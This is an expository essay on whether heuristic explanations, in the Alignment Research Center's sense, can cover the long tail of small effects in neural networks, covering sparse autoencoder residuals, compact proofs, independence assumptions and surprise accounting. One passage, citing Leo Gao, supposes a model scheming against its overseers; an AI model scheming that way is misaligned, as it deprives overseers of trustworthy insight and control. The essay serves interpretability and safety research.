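# Whether heuristic explanations escape the long tail of small contributions in neural networks

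## Why explanations of neural networks leave many small effects out

A heuristic explanation of a neural network is an argument that estimates some behaviour of the network from the regularities people have found in it so far, and treats everything else as independent noise until someone points out a further regularity. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, proposed the idea to address a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Researchers in this field can often find the main mechanism behind a behaviour, but that mechanism leaves out a very large number of small effects, which are too numerous to list but matter too much in total to ignore.

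### Weights, activations and mechanistic explanations

A neural network is a long calculation. Its weights are numbers that stay the same for every input, and a large language model has billions of them. Its activations are the intermediate results for one particular input. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. No programmer chooses the resulting mechanism, so researchers have to look for it.

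A mechanistic explanation is an account of how a network's weights and activations produce a behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives three steps for producing one: decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the description. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives a small example in which a language model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and continues with "DAG". Parts of the model that respond to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote the right first letter in the right place. These parts feed another part that promotes "DAG".

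The obvious candidates for the parts are the network's individual neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several things that seem to have nothing in common. The usual diagnosis is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it smears each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore often train a second, simpler network to pull the concepts apart. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder. Given a vector of activations h, it computes

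z = σ(Uh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c

where U, D, b and c are learned numbers and σ is a simple function that sets many entries to zero. The list z is much longer than h, but on any one input almost all of it is zero. Training pushes the reconstruction ĥ towards h, by penalising the squared distance between them, and at the same time penalises z for having many or large non-zero entries. Each entry of z then stands for one direction in activation space, called a feature or latent, and with luck that direction matches something a person can name. The full set of directions is the dictionary.

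The sparse autoencoder never reconstructs h perfectly, and the difference h − ĥ is its residual. More generally, an explanation's residual is the part of a network's computation or behaviour that the explanation leaves out.

### Measuring the residual

The simplest way to measure the residual is as a share of the variance in the activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, collects several such figures. For one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B model, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share as 0.186 + 2.708 × w^−0.317, where w is the number of latents in the dictionary. By this formula, 16,000 latents leave about 31% of the variance unexplained, a million leave about 22%, and no number of latents leaves less than 18.6%. That floor is extrapolated from the widths the researchers measured, and a different method might beat it, but enlarging the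 same kind of dictionary looks like a slow way to explain the rest.

A component's size is a poor guide to its importance, though. In one Anthropic experiment that the review describes, researchers split a model's activations for a concept into a component chosen for its effect on the output, which held only 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. When they swapped the small component for that of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Braun and colleagues found the opposite case, a sparse autoencoder that used 593 latents to represent a direction with very high variance but, past the first token, almost no effect on the output.

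So researchers also intervene. They run the network, replace the activations at one layer with the reconstruction, let the rest of the calculation proceed, and see how far the loss rises. The usual score, loss recovered, compares that rise with the rise from removing the layer's activations altogether:

loss recovered = (loss with removal − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with removal − original loss)

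The score depends heavily on how the researcher removes the activations. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.2. If setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 8.0, the score is 96%. If setting them to their average values raises the loss to only 5.0, the same reconstruction scores 90%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns against comparing scores that use different removals.

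For a circuit, meaning a small set of parts that supposedly carries out a behaviour, the test is reversed. Researchers keep the circuit, remove what lies outside it, and check whether the behaviour survives. Marks and colleagues tried a version of this with circuits built from sparse autoencoders. Deleting the residuals, which the autoencoders left unexplained, from the main channel between layers severely disrupted the behaviour, so the behaviour depended on them.

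Ameisen and colleagues give the most detailed accounting for a language model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the parts of the network that process information at each token, then replaced those parts with it. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% with 10 million features on an 18-layer model, and 21.7% with 30 million features on the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the transcoder in place, the 18-layer model picked the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts, in a test that excluded prompts the original got wrong or that were easy for it.

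To study a single prompt, the team then adds the missing amounts back in as "error nodes". These make the substitute's output match the original exactly, but they have no inputs and no interpretation; the team writes that they "pop out of nowhere". On average, the method can account for the sources of about 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the total influence running from the prompt to the output avoids error nodes all the way. That is roughly what one would expect if the losses compound at each step, since an average path has 2.3 steps and 0.8 to the power 2.3 is about 0.6. Longer chains of reasoning would lose more.

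Even these figures somewhat overstate how much the method explains, because the graphs took as given which tokens the network's attention layers moved information between. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked what year World War II ended and given three dates to choose from, it picked the right letter, but the graph did not show how it had identified 1945 as correct. Anthropic's team has since published a way to decompose attention as well, in an update on its Transformer Circuits Thread.

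### Three kinds of small contribution

The long tail of small contributions consists of the many parts of a network's computation that either matter very little individually but may matter together, or matter greatly but only on a few inputs. These two kinds of parts cause different problems.

Some effects are negligible individually but large together. Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs to make them readable. For another acronym prompt, they report how the completeness score, the share of important inputs accounted for, changes with the number of nodes they keep. The last column shows the gain in completeness per added node.

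| Nodes kept | Completeness | Gain per added node |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 | 0.021 |
| 55 | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| 137 | 0.83 | 0.0016 |
| 236 | 0.87 | 0.0004 |

The team's default setting keeps 55 nodes. Leaving out any one of the next 181 would make no noticeable difference, but together they add 17 points of completeness. Including them all would mean reading 236 nodes, more than four times as many.

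Other effects are absent on nearly all inputs and large on a few. The same team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Their dictionary was trained on ordinary text and captured little of text like this. Such rare effects barely change the average loss. If a mechanism adds 10 to the loss on one token in a million, which is a catastrophic error on that token, it raises the average by 0.00001, so an explanation could omit the mechanism and still score almost perfectly.

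The long tail also includes arbitrary learned facts. A language model trained on enough news will predict "Obama" after "Barack", which no one could derive from the rules of English or from patterns in other names. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku can add any two numbers below 100, which makes 10,000 sums, and Ameisen and colleagues found shared machinery behind them, such as features that take a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to an answer ending in 5. Ten thousand facts about ten thousand people can't share machinery in this way. The network has an arbitrary fact only because the training data contained it, whereas a rare mechanism may have a reason that someone could find and state in a line.

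### Whether a complete explanation is worth seeking

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott think the long tail defeats mechanistic interpretability. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare the weights of an advanced model, which fill terabytes, with an explanation that a person can hold in mind, which takes up perhaps a kilobyte. If a faithful summary that short existed, they argue, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. In their view, any usable explanation must therefore compress the model, keeping the core features and discarding the long tail of cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. They think discarding these cases is a mistake for safety, because dangerous behaviour often shows up in the way a system handles edge cases. One of their examples is a circuit that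 DeepMind researchers found, after months of work, in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The circuit's performance dropped when the format of the task changed slightly.

The argument is hard to answer for arbitrary facts, since a list of unrelated facts has no short version. In other cases it seems to prove less. Explaining why a model refuses to write malware does not require explaining how it handles French, so one behaviour may have a short explanation even if the whole model has none. The kilobyte limit also applies to human readers; a computer could store and check a much longer explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that meteorologists predict the weather without tracing every molecule. They take this as a reason to study networks from the top down, but it is also an example of a statistical summary capturing very many tiny effects. The point about edge cases still holds,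 because a summary that is right on average can be badly wrong on the inputs that matter most.

Some researchers still want the complete explanation. Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, argues that understanding a model's mechanism matters most when its behaviour fits more than one hypothesis, as when it may be scheming against its overseers. Gao cites progress since 2022, when explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and the behaviours persist when the team sets everything outside the circuit to its average over the training text. But the team gets these circuits by training new models to be sparse, and Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the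 strictest available tests.

A commenter on the essay points out that answering even one question about a network with full confidence requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in it would overturn the answer. The commenter also doubts that heuristic arguments avoid this problem in practice, citing self-repair, where later parts of a network compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one. Because of this compensation, measuring the effect of the removal understates how important the removed part was.

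Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, he blames weak tools and old architectures for much of the apparent tangle. Early audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative responses, counted separately) have one main job, and that only 2 to 4% remain mysterious. If that holds up, describing the parts will be much easier than most people in the field expected, but the long tail would still be a problem. The percentages count neuron poles, not their influence on the output. Cammarata also notes that the percentages change when weaker activations are included, and small contributions would be found among those activations.

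Large laboratories have meanwhile moved towards research that is useful sooner. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand networks fully, had shifted substantially towards research that could, within about 18 months, help safety work.

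Heuristic explanations are meant to avoid both listing every small effect and ignoring the long tail. Researchers describe the structure that makes a behaviour surprising, and presume that the rest is independent noise until someone shows otherwise. One objection is that dangerous behaviour may lie in the part presumed to be noise. The other is that leaving an explanation open to revision doesn't remove the problem of small effects, because someone still has to put in the effort to find the ones that matter.

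## Assuming independence until structure is pointed out

ARC's proposal starts from a rule for guessing. Suppose someone knows the average of X and the average of Y, and wants the average of their product, but knows nothing about how X and Y are related. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, recommend the default

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y]

where E means the average, or expected value. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. Anyone who later notices a connection between X and Y should revise the estimate.

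Mathematicians have long reasoned like this. To guess how often 0 appears among the digits of π, they can treat the digits as random and answer one in ten, without proving anything about π. Christiano and colleagues' main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs below N. Near 10,000, about one number in 85 should begin a pair, which gives roughly one pair between 10,000 and 10,100.

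There are four pairs in that range, the first being 10,007 and 10,009. Some of the gap between this count and the estimate is luck. But the estimate also ignores the fact that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate for large N by about 30%.

A missed connection can also make an estimate completely wrong. The same reasoning again predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes of the form (x, x + 1), and infinitely many of them with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probability of 1 reflects only luck, not the possibility that someone would notice a connection. Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that the probabilities in a heuristic argument never cover this second risk.

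In easier cases, one extra fact corrects the estimate. A quarter of whole numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth by 6, so assuming independence gives an estimate that 1/24 are divisible by both. The true figure is 1/12, because both properties require the number to be even. Among even numbers, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, and these two properties are independent, so the corrected estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12. ARC hopes that neural networks are similar, and that once someone has pointed out the main shared causes, the rest can be treated as independent.

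### The heuristic estimator

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof, and answers "true", "false" or "don't know". Christiano and colleagues want a similar program for heuristic arguments. Their heuristic estimator, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ), takes a formal definition of a quantity X and any number of arguments about it, and always returns a number. With no arguments, it returns a default. Its output is roughly the best guess of someone who has done only the calculations in those arguments. The estimator has to accept several arguments at once because none of them is final. One may give a reason to think X is large, and another a reason to think it is small.

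The paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have. The estimate of a constant is that constant. The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. If someone can prove that X is at least zero, a matching argument keeps the estimate of X at or above zero, whatever other arguments come with it. Adding irrelevant arguments doesn't change the estimate, and neither does repeating or reordering arguments. If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

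Simple candidates fail these requirements, which sound easy to satisfy. Consider an estimator that always returns the midpoint of the best proven bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove more about them. The estimator then gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but the products always add up to 1, because exactly one of them is 1 and the others are 0. Multiplying the estimates for the two factors instead gives 1/4 for each product, so the total is 1.

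In 2022 the heuristic estimator was still only a specification for a program. The three researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they stated two of the six only informally, including the presumption of independence itself. They did not expect every valid argument to improve the estimate. If two hidden effects cancel, pointing out only one of them makes the estimate worse. So an explanation that covers a few more of the small contributions in the long tail is not guaranteed to be more accurate.

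### Why short proofs give weak guarantees

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains why ARC thinks the obvious alternative, formal proof, won't work for large networks. A proof has to cover every possible interaction between a network's parts, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Each interaction leaves an error term, and the proof must assume the worst possible value for it.

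Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the damage in a case small enough to check completely. With funding from ARC, they trained 151 tiny transformers (the kind of network behind language models) to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of inputs. They use a simple mechanism. An attention step weights each number, and the weight is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, so the largest number gets most of the weight. The network then copies that number to the output.

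There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove the accuracy by trying them all. The team also wrote 101 shorter proof strategies that exploit the mechanism to different degrees. The table gives four of the 102 strategies and the computation each requires, rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
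| Cubic: treat the paths through the network separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic: also group similar inputs and assume the worst of each group | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest bounds on two sets of small errors | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The networks and their true accuracy are the same in every row. The second proof takes four million times less compute than the first, yet lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five points. The later proofs guarantee much lower accuracy.

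Gross and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to small errors that multiply. The attention scores form a table with one entry for each pair of numbers, which the network's weights define as a product of four matrices. A single pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, accounts for almost all of the table. In the network they examined most closely, this pattern has a strength (singular value) of about 7,440, while the next strongest has about 15. The team removed the leading patterns from each of the four matrices and found that what remained could change the scores by at most 1.85 within any row. A step from one number to the next changes the score by about 7, so the remainder is too small to put two numbers in the wrong order.

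But finding the 1.85 meant multiplying out all four matrices, which a short proof has to avoid. A bound based on the overall size of each matrix gives 2,732, which is almost 1,500 times too high and about six times the whole range of scores between 0 and 63. A cleverer bound gives 97, and one that takes more computing gives 5.67. These bounds are for one attention step in a one-layer network, and large language models chain together far more matrices. The team suspects that there is often no short description of why such noise doesn't build up, and suggests heuristically estimating typical cases instead of bounding worst cases.

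To test such an estimate, the team filled the four leftover matrices with random values of the same typical size, a hundred times. The largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real figure of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the leftovers are not pure noise. The errors are larger where the numbers are larger, perhaps because a large maximum usually exceeds the runner-up by more, so training does less to remove errors there. Assuming no structure would have been detectably too optimistic, but the estimate would have been off by about 30%, while the crudest worst-case bound was off by a factor of 1,500.

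### Estimating the small errors

Researchers who study circuits already make assumptions of this kind. ARC gives an example from an image-recognition network, in which one neuron responds to curves and passes its signal to a later curve-detecting neuron through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. A researcher looking at the grid might conclude that the later neuron builds its response from the earlier one. This doesn't strictly follow, because the network could also contain an "anti-early curve detector", a neuron that cancels the signal on its way. Researchers assume, without proof, that there is no such neuron until someone finds one.

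That is a sensible way to work, though networks contain mechanisms that offset one another, such as the self-repair described in the previous section.

Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied the same approach to a network with the design that Gross and colleagues studied, but which takes ten different numbers as input instead of four. Wu estimated the average probability that the network assigns to the right answer. For each possible maximum, the method follows probability distributions through the network, storing each one as ten averages, one for each tenth of the distribution.

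The first step needs almost no guessing, because Wu can calculate the distribution of attention scores from the weights. The network then turns scores into shares by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all ten exponentials. Wu first assumes independence at this step, treating the scores of the numbers other than the maximum as separate random draws. The network then computes its support for each possible answer as a sum of four terms: one from the largest number, one from the other nine, one from the last number in the list, and a constant. Wu treats these terms as independent of each other and, within the first two, also treats how much attention a number gets as independent of what it contributes when attended to. The last step converts support into probabilities and averages over the possible maxima.

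The estimate was 0.99992 and the true value was 0.99990, but guessing 1 would have been off by only 0.0001. A harder test added random noise to every weight, which made the network less accurate by varying amounts. Over 100 such copies, the estimates were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. Storing distributions coarsely may explain some of this error, because storing more than ten averages consistently lowered the estimates.

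ARC says the explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but comes much closer to the truth. The comparison isn't exact, because the networks take different numbers of inputs and the studies define accuracy differently. It also matters for safety that a proved accuracy of 95.3% may be too low but can't be too high, whereas Wu's errors were overestimates. Wu also didn't calculate how many bits of surprise the explanation itself contains, but suspected there were too many.

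### The argument for leaving the long tail out

Wu's calculation still processes every weight, so it saves work on interactions and none on parts. The larger hope is that an explanation can pass over most of the long tail without describing it. Spelled out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Surprising behaviour comes from structure in the network.
2. Once people have pointed out that structure, what remains has no structure.
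3. Effects without structure largely cancel.
4. So the remaining effects need no individual account.

ARC offers the first premise as a conjecture, and the second depends on how well people have searched. The third looks like plain statistics, but it has the smallest numerical margin for error.

An output might depend on 10,000 effects, each of size 0.001 and either positive or negative depending on the input. If they all have the same sign, the total has size 10, and a proof that uses no information about how they combine has to allow for that. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. Cancellation makes the typical total about 1% of the worst case, and this estimate doesn't require examining any individual effect.

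Now suppose the effects are slightly correlated. For n effects of size a with an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the standard deviation of the total is

a × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.01 this comes to about 1.0, ten times the figure for independent effects. Even a correlation of 0.0001 raises the spread from 0.1 to 0.14, because there are almost 50 million pairs. When effects are independent, the spread of their total grows with the square root of the number of effects. Any fixed positive correlation, however small, eventually makes it grow in proportion to that number, so the problem gets worse in bigger networks.

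The difference is greatest for rare events, which matter most for safety. Suppose something bad happens whenever the total goes above 1 or below −1. If the signs are independent, the chance of this is less than one in 10²¹. If the signs have a correlation of 0.01 and the total is roughly normal, it happens on about a third of inputs.

A researcher who checked the effects in pairs would probably miss this. With 10,000 inputs, chance alone gives a measured correlation an error of about 0.01, which is as large as the correlation itself. About a third of unrelated pairs would appear at least that strongly correlated. The third premise therefore depends on correlations too weak to notice pair by pair.

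These correlations are much easier to detect in the sum. Computing the total of all 10,000 effects on a hundred inputs is enough to show that it varies by 1.0, rather than the 0.1 expected under independence. This check fails if the effects line up only on inputs outside the hundred, but it catches the ordinary case. Correcting the independence assumption may also take only one sentence. A single shared cause that accounts for 1% of the variation in each effect is enough to produce a correlation of 0.01, and someone could simply point out that cause, just as evenness explained the link between 4 and 6. If the correlation comes from thousands of overlapping causes instead, listing them brings back the long tail.

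Independence isn't enough on its own either. If the signs are independent but positive 55% of the time, the total averages 1.0. So the premise assumes both that the effects average zero and that they are uncorrelated.

### An estimate that starts at zero

Mike Winer of ARC makes the same two assumptions in a worked example from the 2026 post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. So λ(10) = +1, because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) = −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. Winer wants the average S of λ(i) over the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

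The usual way to estimate S is by sampling. Suppose someone picks 1,000 of the numbers at random and finds 530 with +1 and 470 with −1. The sample average is 60/1,000, so S ≈ 0.06. This assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones.

Winer's alternative assumes that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated. The estimate of S therefore starts at zero. Checking a value replaces its default of zero and leaves the others unchanged, so a −1 moves the estimate by −1/2³⁰. After the same 1,000 checks, the sum is again 60, but this method divides it by 2³⁰, which gives an estimate of about 0.00000006.

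Which one is closer depends on the assumptions, and Winer concedes that an estimator like this could perform terribly. Mathematicians have proved that λ averages zero in the long run, but Winer says the independence claim is unproven and would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the primes are spread.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's Claude model (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how several independent checkers confirmed it.

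For λ, the theorem gives a bound on the sum. For every ε > 0 there is a constant C such that

|λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(x)| ≤ C × x^(1/2 + ε)

for all x ≥ 1. Independent random signs would give a sum of around √x, so λ cancels almost as well as coin flips do. The constant is unspecified, so the bound doesn't by itself settle the value at 2³⁰. But √(2³⁰) is 32,768, and a sum of about that size would make S about 0.00003. On that scale, Winer's near-zero estimate is excellent and the sampling estimate of 0.06 is far off.

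The individual values of λ are not independent, and the theorem does not imply that they are. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2i) = −λ(i) for every i. Learning that λ(991332184) = −1 therefore tells us that λ is +1 at half that number, 495666092, although Winer writes that it shouldn't change our guess about any other value. More generally, λ(ab) = λ(a)λ(b), so the values at the primes determine all the rest.

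None of this does much harm when estimating S, because the sum stays small anyway. But someone who presumes independence will estimate the average of λ(i)λ(2i) as 0, when it is actually −1. An explanation of a network could fail in the same way. If it treats some leftover effects as noise and predicts the average output well, that is evidence only about the average output, and it could still get a second quantity built from the same effects completely wrong.

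ARC's answer to such failures is that whenever independence fails, some argument will explain why, and someone can give that argument to the estimator. In this example the argument is one line long. The example also shows the appeal of estimating before there is a proof. Two simple assumptions gave the right order of magnitude for the sum, while proving that the sum always cancels this well took 167 years and 17 million lines of code.

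### Whether statistics and proof belong in one framework

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, was unconvinced by the whole idea. He agreed that statistical guesses often work in mathematics and that simple statistical models often work elsewhere, but he rejected the step from there to a single formal language containing both statistical estimates and logical arguments about structure. He thought ARC had conflated two separate things. DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, he pointed out, but that doesn't mean there is a grand theory combining chemistry with information theory.

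Vaintrob later withdrew part of this after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He was persuaded by the question of why a circuit or program has some very unlikely property, such as never outputting a particular string of bits. Part of the reason may be logical. The program might output 0 whenever the Riemann hypothesis holds over some range, and then a full explanation has to include the fact that the hypothesis holds there. Another part may be statistical, as when a block of code scrambles its input so thoroughly that the chance of a hundred zeros in a row is one in 2¹⁰⁰. A complete explanation of such a program needs both parts, and Vaintrob now thinks that how they fit together is a real research question. The Liouville function is a small example, since estimating its average takes a statistical guess, while the rule λ(2i) = −λ(i) follows from a line of algebra.

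Several of Vaintrob's doubts remain. He expects no help from heuristic arguments where cryptography hides the reason for a behaviour, and he thinks twin primes are a misleading example for promoting work on circuits and networks. He also sees no preferred presumption of independence. That two sets of bits in a circuit behave independently is a mathematical claim about that kind of circuit, and somebody has to establish it case by case. This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the number theory. The same rule that works for twin primes fails for consecutive primes, and nothing in the rule itself distinguishes the two cases. Vaintrob advised ARC to spend less time on universal questions of logic and more on finding out which independence assumptions hold in particular systems.

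## Measuring in bits what an explanation has to cover

A researcher who presumes independence by default still has to decide how much structure to point out. ARC's tool for this is surprise accounting, which scores explanations in bits. An event of probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. Ten heads in a row from a fair coin have a probability of 1 in 1,024, so their surprise is 10 bits. The score is a sum, and lower is better:

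total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first term is roughly the number of free choices in the explanation that happened to fit. Jacob Hilton, who wrote ARC's post introducing the method, later agreed with a reader who said more plainly that the term counts the things that must be true of the network for the explanation to describe it. Anything that follows from an earlier part of the explanation adds nothing to this term. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who knows the explanation and treats everything else as chance.

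These terms correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Gross and colleagues' shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, but there was no common unit for comparing the operations saved with the accuracy lost. Here both terms are in bits, so a researcher can add them.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. It has two halves that read the same eight inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two more gates combine those results, and a seventh combines the last two. A final gate joins the two halves. Every gate is either an AND, which outputs TRUE only if both its inputs are TRUE, or an OR, which outputs TRUE if at least one is. Any wire into a gate may carry a NOT, which flips the signal. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

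| Structure pointed out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as uncertain as a coin flip, so 256 outputs that are all TRUE have a surprise of 256 bits. Stating that the final gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could equally have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits.

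The next pattern concerns the NOT gates. Each wire into a gate in the top half has a partner in the bottom half, and the two wires into the final gate form another pair, for a total of 15. In each of the eight pairs that carry the circuit's inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In each of the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. This pattern takes 15 bits to state. It means that partner signals start out exactly opposite. They then pass through gates that the explanation still treats as random. If two partner gates are of different types, their outputs stay opposite, and if they are the same type, the correlation disappears on average. The correlation therefore halves at each of the three layers, from −1 to −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125, which saves 15.08 bits, so the net saving is less than a tenth of a bit.

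In the last pattern, the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. Specifying this takes seven bits, one for each pair of gates. Partner signals are then opposite all the way through, so the bottom half always outputs the negation of the top half. One of the two outputs must be TRUE, so no surprise remains.

The NOT pattern looks almost useless by itself, but the final step depends on it. The contrast between the steps is greater if someone points out the AND and OR pattern first, while still treating the NOT gates as random. The signals reaching the final gate are then as likely to agree as to disagree, so the seven bits bring no reduction elsewhere and the total rises to 114.25.

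The same thing happens on a smaller scale. The two patterns consist of 22 one-bit facts. Once the explanation includes the final OR gate, stating any one of these facts alone adds a bit and saves nothing. A search that added one fact at a time, keeping only those that lowered the total, would stop at 107.25 bits and never find the 23-bit explanation. Checking pairs of facts works better. For example, it takes two bits to state that the wires into the final gate match and that the two gates feeding them are of different types, and this saves almost 30. This circuit has only 231 pairs to check, but a network with a million candidate facts has about 500 billion. Testing the small parts of a network one by one can therefore make all of them look useless even when some combination of them is the explanation.

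### When a structure is worth stating

Under this accounting, a structure that makes a small contribution, or a group of such structures taken together, belongs in the explanation only if describing it removes more bits of surprise than the description contains.

Whether a small effect is worth including in an explanation depends on how many inputs the explanation has to cover. Suppose an effect raises the probability of the observed output from 0.75 to 0.751. Over 256 inputs, pointing it out saves 256 × log₂(0.751/0.75), or about half a bit, which is less than it takes to state a single fact in the circuit. Over 10,000 inputs, it saves about 19 bits.

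This makes the idea of leaving out the long tail more precise. If a thousand unconnected effects would each save 0.9 bits but take one bit to state, listing them all would add 100 bits to the total. The best explanation therefore omits them and leaves 900 bits of surprise. But if all thousand have a single cause that can be stated in 20 bits, including it improves the explanation by 880 bits. So an effect can fail the test and still matter. A mechanism that acts on one input in a million will usually fail too, even if it could do great harm.

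Memorised facts are the hardest case for short explanations. Suppose a model has learned the birthplaces of 1,000 unrelated people, each born in one of 1,024 towns. With no explanation, each correct answer carries 10 bits of surprise, for a total of 10,000. A lookup table of the right towns removes the surprise but takes 10 bits per entry, so surprise and explanation length still add up to 10,000 bits. ARC accepts such a table as good enough if no explanation has a lower total.

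For addition, however, an explanation could be much shorter than a table of the answers. A table of the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, which have 199 possible answers, takes about 76,000 bits. If someone could describe the shared machinery that Ameisen and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 5,000 bits or fewer, and that description predicted the answers, it would take less than a tenth as many bits as the table.

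Surprise accounting therefore doesn't guarantee short explanations. Explaining a model that had memorised 100 million facts like the birthplaces would take a billion bits, which the method allows. ARC accepts this, and its *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows an explanation to be as large as the network.

Some facts don't need explaining. The same post describes a hypothetical circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs instead of the expected 50%. If all 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were independent coin flips, a gap that large would be about 20 trillion standard deviations. But if only the first ten bits affect the output, there are just 1,024 separate cases, and about 502 of them give 1 instead of the expected 512. The standard deviation is 16, so a shortfall of ten could easily be chance. Knowing that the other 90 bits don't matter removes almost all the surprise, although it doesn't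 predict the 49%. ARC would have the estimator find that number by checking the 1,024 cases.

### Testing whether an explanation is complete

Even if an explanation has a low total, another may have a lower one. ARC proposes comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, also measured in bits. Picking the best of 1,024 random circuits applies 10 bits of optimisation, which can be expected to produce coincidences of about 10 bits. If the best known explanation has a total of 23 bits, it probably attributes to luck something that has a reason. If the total matches the amount of optimisation, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

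Hilton's circuit passes the test. He chose the gates and NOTs of the top half at random, built the bottom half as its negation and joined the two with an OR. A random circuit of the same shape would meet the explanation's 23 conditions about once in 8.4 million tries. Hilton built in exactly those conditions, so barring a fluke there is nothing more to find. The explanation here amounts to a proof, but a good explanation need not. If a circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input thoroughly, ARC would expect to do no better than treat the output as random.

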